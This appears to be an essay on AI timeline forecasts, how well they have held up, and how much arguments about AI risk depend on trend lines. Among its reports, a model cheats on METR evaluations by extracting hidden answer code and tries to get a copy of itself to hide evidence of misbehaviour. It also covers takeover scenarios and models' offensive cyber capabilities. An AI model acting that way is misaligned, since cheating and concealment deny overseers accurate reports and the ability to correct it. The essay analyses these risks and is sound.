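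The group's switch to uplift replaced an uncertain target with an uncertain starting point. This is probably an improvement, because better studies could measure how much AI helps engineers today, while nobody can measure the horizon of an AI that doesn't exist yet. For now, though, the growth rate also rests on surveys. Anthropic's employees reported an uplift of 1.25 in one survey and 4 in another seven months later, so the extra output doubled about every two months. Correcting for an unusually strong model lengthens the doubling time to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

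The group's other new method uses revenue. According to the fuller text of the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the leading company's annual revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters extend that relationship and guess how much annual revenue a company would have when it first had an AC. They are less sure of this guess than of the one for uplift, so they give the method less weight.

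With Kokotajlo's estimates, the methods based on horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he supplied the guesses for all three methods, which also use the same projection of effective compute. The authors acknowledge that they may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views, although they mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing their numbers.

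| Forecast published | Kokotajlo's median for an AC | Lifland's median for an AC |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Both medians shifted earlier by about two years in under eight months, but Lifland's 80% interval in August ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

### The November 2026 update

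Lifland and colleagues published again in November because METR had found that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. This time they forecast when a SAR, the milestone after the AC, would arrive by extending trends in several measures of how far AI had taken over research.

| What they extended | Assumption | Date of a SAR |
|---|---|---|
| AI's research taste | The recent pace continues in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
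| Labour uplift, as researchers report it | Exponential growth | mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | The recent trend continues | late 2027 |
| Extra uplift from each point on the capability index | It keeps rising in a straight line | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple feedback model | AI can keep improving itself without more chips | some time in 2027 |
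| The AI Futures Model, filtered | AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

All the authors now expect a SAR in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development much. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35 to 65%. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds of a SAR before 2029.

Most of the dates in the table fall in 2027, but they aren't independent, because much of the evidence behind them comes from one company over about a year. The earliest date also comes from an unusual subset of the model's runs. The group runs the model many times with different parameters, and for this date it kept only the runs that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up. In Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, a speed-up that large had a probability of less than 4%. In a typical run that the group kept, AI already had the research taste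 of a median researcher by September 2026. If the model is wrong about why progress sped up, these runs match the present for the wrong reason, and their predictions for 2027 deserve little trust. The group looked for the cause of the model's error but reached no firm conclusion.

A threshold is still involved, because a SAR needs the taste of the best human researcher. The wider the gap between the best researchers and typical ones, the later the SAR would arrive. In the August update, Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that an experiment chosen by a top researcher was worth about four times as much as one chosen by a median researcher.

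Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects to the self-reported uplift. He calculates that if AI made researchers seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. By his calculation, this implies an uplift of about 1.3 times. That understates the full uplift, since GPT-5.2 is itself much better than no AI, but it still suggests that people report larger gains when asked for a multiple than when asked what they would give up. Tadepalli also thinks Anthropic probably gave its researchers more compute for experiments, in which case AI's help explains less of the speed-up.

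His other objection is to the step from a SAR to TED-AI. Faster AI research is evidence about when AI will automate that research, but the resulting AI might not outperform experts in other fields until someone collects data from those fields. People with long timelines often expect the delay at this step, and METR's findings give them no reason to change their minds. Mowshowitz, who takes the danger of a very fast 2027 seriously, puts the chance of a SAR that year somewhat below 50%. He points out that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can greatly change the date.

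### Aschenbrenner's forecasts after two years

Nobody can grade a forecast for 2027 yet, but the same forecasters made many predictions with earlier deadlines. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard*, which an author using AI assistance posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2026, graded eight of Aschenbrenner's main claims:

| Claim | Grade in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Models outperform college graduates across knowledge work by 2025–26 | On track |
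| Compute and algorithms each gain half an OOM a year | On track |
| Spending accelerates towards trillion-dollar scale | On track, ahead of forecast |
| Open-source models fade | Wrong |
| Models do an AI researcher's work by 2027 | Open |
| The US government starts an AI project by 2027–28 | Open |
| Intelligence explosion in 2027–29 | Too early |
| Superintelligence gives one side a decisive advantage in the 2030s | Too early |

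The grade for compute and algorithms relies on an audit from the one-year mark, which found the overall pace "roughly supported" even though individual models were up to half an order of magnitude above or below the trend line. The scorecard lists revenue as behind Aschenbrenner's projection of about $100 billion a year, but Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that OpenAI and Anthropic together reached that figure in July. The projection was about right for the industry but too high for any one company, since Anthropic was at around $65 billion in September.

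Aschenbrenner's record is clearly better on what companies would build than on how governments would respond. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, counted eight concrete predictions about technology and infrastructure that had come true by May 2026, including that letting models compute for longer would be the next big source of progress. He counted eight others that had failed, and his examples are political: a voluntary merger of the AI labs, trillions of dollars from Congress, a coalition of democracies and tighter export controls. It may be too early to call some of these failures, because Aschenbrenner expected the labs to join a national project only in 2027 or 2028.

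His central forecast may be hard to grade. The scorecard's author plans to mark it wrong if no system has automated "a meaningful fraction" of AI research engineering by the start of 2028, and has asked readers to suggest a definition of "meaningful".

### *AI 2027* at about three-quarters speed

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo published *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, which compared their scenario with events. For each measured quantity, they estimated how fast reality had moved relative to the scenario. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. The scenario had a leading company reaching $500 billion in June, and OpenAI reached that value in October. The increase took six months instead of two, which is a third of the forecast pace.

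The group put overall progress at about 65% of the forecast pace. Coding scores were well behind. By mid-2025 the best model had reached 74.5% on a standard test of software fixes, up from 72%, but the scenario had predicted 85%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace in a central run of the original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the group's published curve, which contained an error.

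The authors raised the overall figure to about 75% in July and gave a range of 70 to 90% in August. The July increase is no larger than the effect of changing the averaging method, since averaging individual predictions instead of categories had already given 75% in February, though the authors considered that a worse measure. Revenue has since gone far ahead of the scenario, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was earning over 1.7 times as much.

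Kokotajlo and his colleagues calculated that an AC would arrive in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace. They corrected only the scenario's speed and assumed it was right about how much progress an AC would require.

A score below 100% also doesn't mean the authors were generally too optimistic. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by one co-author on his blog Astral Codex Ten, described the scenario as roughly the fastest fifth of possible outcomes. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had already moved to 2028, but the scenario kept 2027 because he still thought it was the single most likely year. Other team members had later medians.

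### Forecasts that were too slow

Other forecasters have mostly erred in the opposite direction. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Extrapolating the long-run trend gave a little under 20 hours, and she went higher in case the recent faster growth continued. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks. By March she thought it hardly plausible that agents would still be failing half of all 24-hour tasks in December, and she raised her guess to over 100 hours. GPT-6 Astra reportedly manages about 40 hours, a working week. That is at the top of her January range and well below her March guess, although companies have released stronger models since.

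Cotra's 2020 forecast of transformative AI made a similar error over a longer period. According to an Astral Codex Ten passage quoted in a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, she came close on companies' willingness to spend and on the price of computation. But she expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year, and the true figure was about 200%.

Todd compared 18 months of predictions by superforecasters (people with excellent records in geopolitical forecasting), AI experts, the public and himself with what happened. Nearly all underestimated the pace of progress. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but the best score had reached 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers,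 the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open mathematics problem was about 2054. AI appears to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Leaders of AI companies were the main group to expect progress too soon, and they were only slightly off. Todd suggests that what they predicted would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months.

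Some forecasters also changed their minds in the wrong direction. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt lengthened his timelines after GPT-5 because progress that year hadn't been unusually fast. He thought that automating AI research before 2028 would probably require a large break in the trend. The AI Futures Project lengthened its own forecast that December, for different reasons, and within a year its model had badly underestimated AI's effect on research at Anthropic. The size of that miss depends on METR's estimate of the speed-up. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speed-up from all causes were only 1.3-fold, in which case AI's share would be about 1.24-fold, far less than the 1.7-fold that was very unlikely under the model.

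### What a short record can test

All these predictions except Cotra's 2020 forecast date from the past two and a half years, and their errors are closely related. Todd says his early forecasts were too slow mainly because he put them halfway between the long-run trend and the faster one that began in 2024. Anyone who expected the faster trend to last would have predicted benchmarks, time horizons and revenue well, but all three successes would have come from the same correct judgement.

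This record mainly tests premise 2, that the trends would continue, and supports it. It hasn't tested anyone's threshold, because Jurkovic's month and a half and Lifland's ten years are both far beyond any 80% horizon METR has measured. Two forecasters who used the same trend line and differed only in their thresholds would have identical scores today. If a leading company still can't do without its engineers when horizons pass a month and a half, the lower threshold was wrong.

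Accurate forecasts of a measured quantity also haven't ensured accurate forecasts of its consequences. Todd and most of the forecasters he studied underestimated AI's abilities but correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output by now. Someone who predicted the benchmarks perfectly but assumed the economy would keep pace would have been badly wrong about the economy. *AI 2027* described China consolidating its AI companies into a national effort by mid-2026. Its authors agree that this hasn't happened, and they count public attention to AI as their largest quantitative error.

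Defenders of the 2027 dates can answer that automated research is a different kind of consequence, because a lab can use a new model on the day it finishes training, without waiting for customers, regulators or parliaments. The best test of that answer is uplift, meaning how much AI helps research inside the companies. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded uplift as behind the scenario, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. But in November, the same group used METR's estimate for Anthropic and put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the scenario.

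## How much of the case for AI risk rests on the trends

Even a perfect forecast of AI's abilities would not settle whether such AI is dangerous, which is premise 4. A model's time horizon doesn't show what the model would aim at, whether its developers could stop it, or who else might use it to cause harm.

### Whether, when, how fast and how much warning

People who argue about AI risk often run four questions together, and trends help with them to very different degrees.

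| Question | What trends can contribute | What else an answer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Is advanced AI dangerous? | Only an idea of what it will be able to do | Evidence about its aims, human control and misuse |
| When will it arrive? | A date for any chosen threshold | The right threshold |
| How fast will the last steps come? | AI's present effect on the pace of research | A theory of how far that feedback goes |
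| How much warning will people get? | The time from one measured level to the next | Tests that reveal danger, and people able to respond |

The answers can vary independently. Kurzweil expected machines to surpass people within the century and welcomed it. Someone else might be sure that such machines would be lethal but not expect them before 2090. Knowing the date also doesn't tell us how fast progress will be afterwards. If a company automates its research in 2028, superintelligence could arrive within months or take another decade, and the trend lines up to 2028 might look the same in both cases. Warning depends partly on speed, but even slow progress gives little warning if models behave well only when tested.

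A chart of how often models misbehave would be hard to interpret as a measure of danger, because a falling line could mean either that models had better aims or that they had become better at hiding bad ones. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported this behaviour. It added that seeing much less of this behaviour in future models could make it more worried, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

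### Warnings about the next few years

One way to test how much an argument depends on trends is to remove every claim that a measured quantity will keep growing and see what conclusion the remaining claims support.

*Situational Awareness* relies on extrapolation for its dates and for much of its account of how fast AI would advance, because Aschenbrenner uses the trend line to estimate how much progress an intelligence explosion would bring. His argument about supervision doesn't depend on the extrapolations. Developers steer models largely by having people rate their answers, which stops working when people can't judge the answers. He imagines a superhuman model writing a million lines of code in a programming language it invented, and a human rater who can't tell whether the code contains a back door. He also argues that AI companies guard their secrets too poorly to keep them from a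 foreign government. Both problems would be just as real if the model arrived in 2040, but then they wouldn't be a reason to expect or want a government-led AI project by 2027 or 2028.

The AI Futures Project's call for a pause in November 2026 explicitly depends on when a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will arrive. Lifland and colleagues argue that if a SAR is coming in 2027, it is extremely urgent to pause or substantially slow frontier development, ideally across the whole industry and then by international agreement. They give two reasons that don't depend on trends. Companies are not on track to align a SAR, meaning to give it the aims they intend, and a company that let a misaligned SAR build its successors would be in a very bad position. China could also probably steal the training recipe, and perhaps the model itself. But if a SAR were 15 years away, companies might be able to fix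 both problems without stopping. The group wants a pause rather than more research and better security because a SAR could arrive so soon.

Christiano's warning is more striking because he had long expected AI to develop gradually. In September, two months before METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) quoted him on a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. In a November podcast interview, Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go ahead at full speed.

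If a takeover within the year would require superintelligence, Christiano's estimates of a takeover risk above 10% and a one-in-three chance of superintelligence imply a takeover risk above 30% once superintelligence exists. Only the one-in-three estimate depends on extrapolating the trends. The 30% reflects his view of alignment research. As Patel summarises that view, fixing the ways models cheat and building better graders will help for the next few generations, but no single current approach is more likely than not to let people control a superintelligence. Christiano hopes that AIs will find a solution during the intelligence explosion.

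Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, retells a scenario in which a swarm of AI agents inside a company gains control of it and copies itself elsewhere. Billions of copies then take over the internet's infrastructure and overthrow the US government. Christiano stresses that the timing is highly uncertain. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano might have outlined a remarkably similar world in 2016, apart from the dates. This supports the view that the core of his case doesn't come from the trends. A critic could also object that the argument has changed too little, given how much developers have learned in ten years about how trained models behave.

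### Arguments with a distant date or none

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI decline to say when superintelligence will arrive. They compare their forecast to predicting that an ice cube will melt in hot water, which is easy even though nobody can predict the path of each molecule. They argue that developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them, and that training a system to behave a certain way doesn't reliably give it the intended aim. For example, evolution favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food, but their descendants invented sweeteners with no calories. They conclude that a superintelligence with unintended aims would have uses for the resources people need to live, and that people would lose any fight over those resources.

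This argument depends almost entirely on its claims about training, which are disputed, and hardly at all on the extrapolations. Developers can examine a model and correct it during training, whereas evolution has no intentions to check an animal against. Today's models also mostly do what people ask. When Kokotajlo debated the researcher Ege Erdil in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), one of their main disagreements was how relevant the apparent niceness of current AIs is to systems that greatly outnumber and outthink people. Capability trends can't settle that question. Yudkowsky and Soares want an immediate international ban on further development. This does require a claim about timing, but only the weak one that nobody can rule out superintelligence soon.

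In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out his case for AI risk as six premises about the period up to 2070. He gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| Developers can afford to build AI that plans, understands its strategic position and beats the best humans at important tasks | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
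| It is much harder to build such AI without a tendency to seek power than to build a version that has the tendency but still looks attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's six probabilities gives about 5%, an estimate he later raised to more than 10%. Only the premise about building such AI depends directly on trends, and he drew partly on Cotra's forecast for it. Raising that premise's probability from 65% to 100% increases the total from 5% to only 8%. Doubling his 40% for the premise about the difficulty of building safe systems would double the total.

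The result is insensitive to trends partly because 2070 was half a century away. If he had asked about 2030, a reasonable person might have given the premise anything from 5% to 60%, depending on which trend line they trusted. With his other numbers unchanged, the total would range from 0.4% to 4.7%. But those numbers might change too, since developers with less time are less likely to solve the problem of control.

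The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the evidence chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, depends least on the trends. According to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, 100 experts contributed to its 220 pages, which cover deepfakes, manipulation, job losses, the use of AI in real cyberattacks, the heightened threat of new biological weapons, and the growing difficulty of testing models that can detect when they are being studied. Much of this has already happened. The review treats a slowdown, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration as all plausible by 2030, so it doesn't depend on any one of them. But the evidence is firmest for harms that fall far short of human extinction, and an argument that relies less on projected abilities can establish less about systems that don't exist yet.

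### Rising benchmarks and slow effects

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, accept that AI is improving quickly on benchmarks, but argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that this doesn't mean it will affect the world rapidly. They distinguish inventing AI methods from developing useful products and getting people to adopt them. People and organisations have to change their habits before they benefit from a technology, and in dangerous work they have good reason to go slowly. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electric motors because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. A model that passes the bar exam can't necessarily do a lawyer's job, which involves much more than answering exam questions.

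This argument contains an extrapolation too, from the adoption of earlier technologies to the adoption of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also make an argument about control that doesn't depend on this extrapolation. They don't think safety has to depend on a model's aims, because companies can also monitor a system, restrict its access and build in ways to shut it down. They expect a company to give a system important responsibilities only after it has proved reliable in minor ones.

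They would predict the small economic effects seen so far, and many people who use AI at work share their impression. One reader told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he used AI all day in a real job and saw nothing like the progress Patel described. Patel partly agrees in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), having argued for a year and a half that models' inability to learn on the job limits their usefulness. He still expects superintelligence by 2030.

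The comparison with electricity is weakest inside the AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that companies still control what their models have access to, and that OpenAI did detect the incidents involving GPT-5.6 Sol. Their view of the danger therefore depends heavily on speed. If AI's effects spread over decades, people can find and correct failures while they are small. But a company that goes from automated research to superintelligence in a year gets few chances to learn from small failures, and one system's reliability in minor tasks may be a poor guide to how a much stronger successor will behave.

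### Extrapolation used to reassure

Forecasters usually extend trend lines to argue that danger is close, but in August 2025 METR used them to argue that it wasn't close yet. It concluded that further incremental development of models like OpenAI's GPT-5 was unlikely to let AI automate AI research or "replicate" outside human control. It defined an incremental improvement as one no larger than the step from o3 to GPT-5. METR later acknowledged that this argument was close to circular, because a model whose abilities improve only a little is almost by definition unlikely to become dangerous.

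METR's November report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max used a fixed period of six months instead. METR measured the model's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to nearly six hours. It repeatedly resampled its data to get a range of plausible horizons and growth rates for OpenAI's models, and projected each forward. It also started the projections 60 days early, in case OpenAI had been using equally capable models internally before the release. The 97.5th percentile of the results for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes, and METR thought most other reasonable calculations would stay below 20 hours. Reaching 20 hours in six months would have taken a doubling every two months.

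METR then argued that 20 hours wasn't enough for either danger. A model at that level would still fail more than half the time at tasks such as writing an efficient program to play ultimate tic-tac-toe perfectly. METR's threshold for automated research was speeding up researchers more than tenfold. It thought this would require automating almost all engineering, because reviewing and correcting AI-written code can take more than a tenth of the time needed to write it. It also relied on the gap between benchmarks and real work, since some agents could solve hour-long coding problems but still made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

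This use of a trend is more reliable in several respects. It covers six months instead of several years, and it needs only an upper limit on ability, whereas a forecast of danger needs the level at which danger begins. The gap between test tasks and real work strengthens a reassuring forecast, though it weakens an alarming one. METR also didn't have to know what the model would aim for, because a system too weak to take over can't do so whatever its aims.

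Preparing too early wastes effort, but trusting a false reassurance could do much more harm, because people may not prepare at all. METR warned that an algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in compute could break the trend. It also relied on statements from OpenAI that it hadn't verified, and left out misuse and most forms of sabotage.

The margin turned out to be thin. Three months after METR's report, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours, close to the worst case METR had projected for OpenAI's models two months after that. Part of the rise came from METR's change of task set, and METR had made no projection for Anthropic. The threshold also looks less secure. By Cotra's estimate, the doubled pace of progress at Anthropic in October 2026 required researchers to work about ten times as fast, roughly the speed-up METR had treated as a sign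 of serious danger. If she is right, Anthropic reached that speed-up about five months after the end of the period METR had covered, when the best public models reportedly had horizons of about a working week. METR's conclusion may well have been correct for the six months it covered, but it couldn't have been extended for long.

In its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR expected that extending its method to rapidly improving models would take considerable work. By June 2026, it could not get a measurement it trusted. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. The interval around the 71-hour figure ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR instead judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model wasn't significantly ahead of its rivals,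 and so couldn't fully automate AI research. In 2025, METR had used the trend to judge the successors of a model it had measured, but here it relied partly on the trend to judge the model it was testing. That works poorly if the model has broken away from the trend, which is the case that matters most.

METR has since broadened its approach. Its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes three separate analyses with AI companies. One would examine internal incidents and whether training hides signs of worse misalignment, and another would assess whether a company's agents could do serious harm undetected. The third would estimate how much AI is accelerating the growth of capabilities, and only this one could draw mainly on trend lines.

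### Trends in cyberattack skills

Some trends track abilities much closer to harm than general software work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates time horizons for tasks in which a model has to find and exploit weaknesses in a computer system. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the 80% horizon doubled every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026. The previous November, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months. The length of task a model can complete grows about threefold a year at the older rate and sixfold at the newer one.

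Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were well above even the faster trend, and AISI couldn't tell whether they marked a new one. Its test had only six tasks of eight hours or longer, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models, but this limit understates what they can do. Without it, they succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. Other data point to a similar or slightly slower pace. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the firm Lyptus Research tested models with the help of ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024.

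AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model has to break into step by step. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models solved its hardest range, Zero Energy, in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved this range, which has stronger security than AISI's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the quickest in 5 hours 18 minutes at an estimated cost of $50. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

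These results shorten the step from ability to harm. Criminals and hostile states already want to carry out break-ins, so the concern doesn't depend on a theory of what AI will want. Trends can also help estimate when more people will have the ability. AISI found that in June 2026 the best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, was four to seven months behind the leading closed models. If that gap persists, anyone could have a model able to solve Zero Energy by about the middle of 2027.

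Even so, the trend doesn't measure the harm. Defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses first, and the damage from attacks will depend on how quickly organisations fix them. AISI cautions that its data can't predict when AI will reach a particular threshold or how well it will do against real, defended systems. Governments have nonetheless treated the results as a reason to act. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) reports that the cyber agencies of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand urged organisations in June to act early, because assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date within months. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the December results in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which says that all organisations face the changed risk.

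### Acting before the date is known

People who disagree about when advanced AI will arrive can still agree on much of what to do about it. Kokotajlo thinks there is a more than 50% chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts that chance at about 20%, with a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. Patel recounts that they agreed either probability was high enough for society to need a serious plan.

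Suppose a safety measure would cut the chance of a $100 trillion disaster by one percentage point if such AI arrives before 2029, and would be useless otherwise. The measure is worth $200 billion if the chance of early arrival is 20%, and $500 billion if it is 50%. People who hold these two estimates would disagree only about measures that cost between those amounts. The forecast date matters much more for an expensive measure such as a long pause than for better security, which would also be useful if the AI came in 2040.

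The best argument for starting early is that some preparations take a long time. If a government needs two years to strengthen its networks, and the length of cyber tasks AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months, that length will grow about 34-fold before the government finishes. To be ready for AI that can carry out an attack that would take an expert a month (160 hours), the government would have to start when AI could manage tasks of a little under five hours. In spring 2026, Mythos Preview was already solving all of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more.

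Christiano applies similar reasoning to a pause. He wants AI companies to stop making algorithmic progress until they can secure their models and research secrets. If a company waits until it has a dangerous system, a foreign government may steal the system or the methods behind it, and the company might then be unable to slow down even if it saw its models going wrong.

There are also good reasons to wait, especially before taking steps with serious downsides. Researchers will know more about the dangers of advanced AI once they can study more advanced models, and rules written too early may address the wrong problem. A pause delays medical and scientific benefits, and a country that pauses alone may lose its lead. If the public saw an early pause as a false alarm, governments might also find it harder to impose another when it mattered more. Patel highlights a line from the debate between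 Kokotajlo and Erdil: "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake."

The first International AI Safety Report, published in 2025, called this choice an evidence dilemma, because early measures may prove unnecessary but conclusive evidence may come too late. Waiting makes sense only if the evidence will arrive in time to act on it. That depends on how fast the last steps come, which is hard to predict from the trends. Mowshowitz concludes that a plan is bad if it fails when superintelligence arrives in 2027 or if it has no fallback for a later arrival.

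One way to avoid choosing a date is to commit in advance to act when a measurement crosses a threshold. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". It applies when overall progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors in early November 2026 that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had probably already met it. Most of the evidence is redacted, so outsiders can't easily tell which of them is right, and a threshold offers little protection if people can't agree on when a company has crossed it.
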